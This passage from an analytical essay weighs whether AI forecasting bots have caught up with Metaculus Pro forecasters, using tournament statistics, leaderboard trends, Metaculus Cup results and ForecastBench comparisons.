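
Matching the Pros could also mean that a single bot matches a single Pro, or that it matches the whole Pro team. In Summer 2026 the best bot came fifth in the individual ranking, above six of the ten Pros. Even allowing for some luck, this is good evidence that the best bots are close to a typical Pro. The Pro team is harder to beat, and in spring the top bot lost to it by 4.51 points.

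### How many questions it would take

In spring, scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points. Suppose the Pros are really better by *d* points per question, and the standard deviation is *s*. For an 80% chance of detecting that lead with a one-sided test at the 5% level, a tournament needs about this many questions:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × s ÷ d)²

A result is significant if it is at least 1.645 standard errors below zero, and the extra 0.842 gives an 80% chance of getting such a result. With *s* at 18 and *d* at 1, the formula gives about 2,000 questions. In spring, the Pros answered 99 questions that counted. At that rate, with three seasons a year, collecting 2,000 would take almost seven years, and the bots would have changed many times by then.

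The formula assumes that the questions are independent and that the spread stays the same. The summer result implies a wider spread, roughly 32 points if there were again about a hundred questions. That would raise the number of questions needed to more than 6,000. Even with spring's narrower spread, 99 questions are enough to reliably detect only a gap of about 4.5 points or more.

### Why a single win is easy to get

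The same uncertainty makes it likely that bots will outscore the pros sooner or later. If a higher score alone counts as beating the pros, the Metaculus question on whether any AI system will do so before 2030 sets a low standard.

Suppose the Pros stay 1.25 points better, and every tournament has the spring tournament's standard error of 1.82 points. The bots would then have about a 25% chance of finishing ahead of the Pros in each tournament, since they would need to beat their expected result by about 0.7 standard errors. If Metaculus keeps running three tournaments a year, roughly ten remain before 2030, and the bots would have about a 94% chance of winning at least one. If the teams were exactly equal, the bots would have a 50% chance of winning each tournament and a 99.9% chance of winning at least one.

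These figures assume that the gap never changes, that luck in one tournament is independent of luck in the next, and that the Pros take part every season, which they did not in Fall 2025. With six tournaments instead of ten, the 94% chance falls to 82%. The size of the gap matters much more. If the Pros were really 4.87 points better, which is the bottom of the spring interval, the bots would have about a 4% chance of winning at least one of ten tournaments. But bots have been improving, and noisier tournaments would make an upset more likely.

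A user could therefore give a forecast close to the crowd's 98% without expecting bots ever to become more accurate than the Pros. The question would be more interesting if it required a clear win for the bots. Metaculus calls a Pro win clear when the whole 95% interval is on the Pros' side of zero. If the two teams were equally accurate, the bots would have about a 22% chance of at least one clear win in ten tournaments by the same standard.

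### Is the comparison fair?

The Pros have far more time for each question than the bots, and they can discuss it. The bots' time limit matters less than it seems. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a language model can do in half an hour research that would take a human forecaster a week. De Neufville works with Preseen, which builds forecasting bots.

Discussion is probably a larger advantage for the Pros. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites randomized trials in which teams of forecasters consistently did better than individuals, and describes discussion as essential to how superforecasters work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but it is reasonable to let humans talk in a test of their best performance. However, each Pro's score then reflects what the other nine had written, so a bot that beats six Pros on its own has done better than the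 individual ranking suggests.

The Pros also use language models. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. Bots would probably do better against humans who didn't use such tools, though few professional forecasters now work without them.

Numeric questions may have favored the bots. Bots gained points on some of them by putting spikes on whole numbers, and Metaculus may have missed some of these questions. In spring the bots led by 3.47 points on 21 numeric questions. If that entire lead came from spikes, the bots' overall score without them would fall from −1.25 to about −2.0. Spikes could therefore have changed the result slightly, but they could not have produced most of the improvement since 2025.

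Metaculus also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within a question's range, so bots aren't penalized for their worst errors. The interface that human forecasters use prevents the same mistake. Most of the rejected forecasts that Metaculus knows of came from its own bots running weaker models. Those bots were not on the bot team, so the rejections probably had little effect on the gap.

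A more serious limitation is that the questions are all short-term. The spring questions resolved within months, and matching the Pros on next month's gasoline price is weak evidence that bots would match them on questions that take ten years to resolve.

Metaculus has commercial interests on both sides of the contest. It offers its Pros' forecasts to clients, and it disclosed when announcing the summer tournament that donations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI help pay for running its bots (Metaculus, 2026).

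### Why plain models still trail

The Pros are still far ahead on FutureEval's model leaderboard. In November 2026, Metaculus listed the Pros at about 34 points, the Community Prediction at about 24, and the best model, Claude Opus 5 (on a high reasoning setting), at about 16.

The leaderboard, unlike the tournaments, measures how well each model forecasts without an elaborate scaffold or teammates. Metaculus runs its simple Metac Bots on most open questions and calculates a skill score for each model from head-to-head results, with GPT-4o set at zero. A point is roughly comparable to a peer score point in a tournament.

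Those differences account for much of the 18-point gap. In Fall 2025 the five best scaffolded bots beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question, and in spring the team of ten scored about 3 points higher than its best member. Subtracting both leaves the Pros ahead by 4 to 10 points. The rest could come from different questions, or from developers switching to newer models during the season. The Pros' score is also a running average since the first model's first forecast, so it reflects much more than their recent results.

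Scores from different dates are hard to compare. An earlier version of the leaderboard had the Pros at 36 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 19.5, which is higher than any model scored in November. The lower scores in November are unlikely to mean that models became worse at forecasting. Metaculus recalculates the scores as questions resolve, and it must have either lowered the score of Opus 4.5 or dropped it from the list.

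This matters for forecasts based on the trend. Metaculus fits a line to the best models' scores by release date, and as of May 2026, the line was projected to reach the Pros' level around June 2027. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July, the blogger Scott Alexander extended the line to July and added nine months of progress, or about 8 points, to account for scaffolding. That put the best bots at 31 against the Pros' 36. At 0.9 points a month, the bots would catch up in about six months, around January 2027.

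The tournament results suggest that this forecast was too cautious, since a team of bots was already nearly level with the Pros in spring, but the leaderboard suggests that it was too optimistic. Alexander's figures imply that plain models would score about 23 in July, but the best one scored 16 in November. Adding 8 points for a scaffold gives 24, about 10 points behind the Pros. At 0.9 points a month, closing that gap would take until autumn 2027. Some of the newest models may not have had enough resolved questions to appear, and recalculated scores may explain part of the shortfall. Still, the forecast isn't very reliable if updating the leaderboard moves it by nine months.

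By November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considered specialized AI forecasters at least as good as top humans and expected plain models to catch up by the end of the year. An 18-point gap makes the second prediction look very unlikely, at least on Metaculus' scale. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, had given Alexander access to its system for the July article.

### Results in the Metaculus Cup

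The best bots have risen steadily in the Metaculus Cup rankings. In early 2025, metac-o1 came 25th. That summer, Mantic's bot came eighth of 549 and was the first bot to reach the top ten, according to a press report quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). *A Watershed Moment for Machine Prescience* (2026) reports that Mantic's bot came fourth in the autumn. In Spring 2026, Preseen's bot came third, behind two humans.

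In early July, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup and a 95% chance that one would win a cup before 2030. About ten cups would finish in that time. A constant 15% chance in each would give only about an 80% chance of at least one win, so the users must have expected the bots' chances to improve.

The bots may have improved faster than expected. On 20 August, the bot laertes led the summer cup with 661 points, 40 more than the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places. Those standings were not final, but 15% looks low in hindsight, with the next cup due to open eight days later. The autumn cup runs until 1 January 2027.

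A cup win would be less impressive than a win over the Pro team. Ben Wilson, who runs the bot comparisons at Metaculus, pointed out after Mantic finished eighth that the contest had only 60 questions and that most contestants were amateurs. The best bot's rank also tends to rise as more good bots enter, even if no single bot improves. De Neufville said cup placings are "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

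### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, is the strongest outside claim of parity. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also indistinguishable, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

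ForecastBench has two types of questions. Its dataset questions come from sources such as economic statistics and stock prices, and AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on these in May. Its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often require judgement about one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions as well.

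The institute noted that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also noted that its comparison becomes less reliable with time because the superforecasters' predictions date from 2024. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters had mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts.

Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters could see the market price, which is itself a forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 ForecastBench entries against these prices. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, so each would count as significantly better than the market if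 tested on its own.

That analysis weakens the case for most of the AI systems more than for Cassi's. But the superforecasters' market score is based on just 57 resolved questions from one day in July 2024, and the AI systems answered different ones. Metaculus' tournaments have fewer questions than ForecastBench, but the bots and Pros answer the same ones at nearly the same time, so the tournaments are the better test of whether bots have caught up.

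### Could bots pull far ahead?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect bots to stop improving near the human level. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, they argue that forecasting has a high "irreducible error", because much of what happens is random, and that skilled humans are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans working in teams with simple automated tools.

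Parity alone can't test this prediction, because bots should reach it either way. They should then level off if Kapoor and Narayanan are right, or go on to build a large lead if they are wrong. The two teams' forecasts have become much more similar, but that doesn't settle it either. Both teams may be approaching the limit of what anyone can know, or they may just be reading the same news and using the same models.

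Alexander generally disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan but has found no decisive argument against this prediction. He expects the evidence to be clear within two years, but it may take longer if it has to come from Metaculus. If scores vary as much as they did in spring, detecting a 5-point bot lead would take about 80 geopolitical questions. The spring tournament covered 17 subject areas, so the Pros would probably need several seasons to answer that many geopolitical questions.
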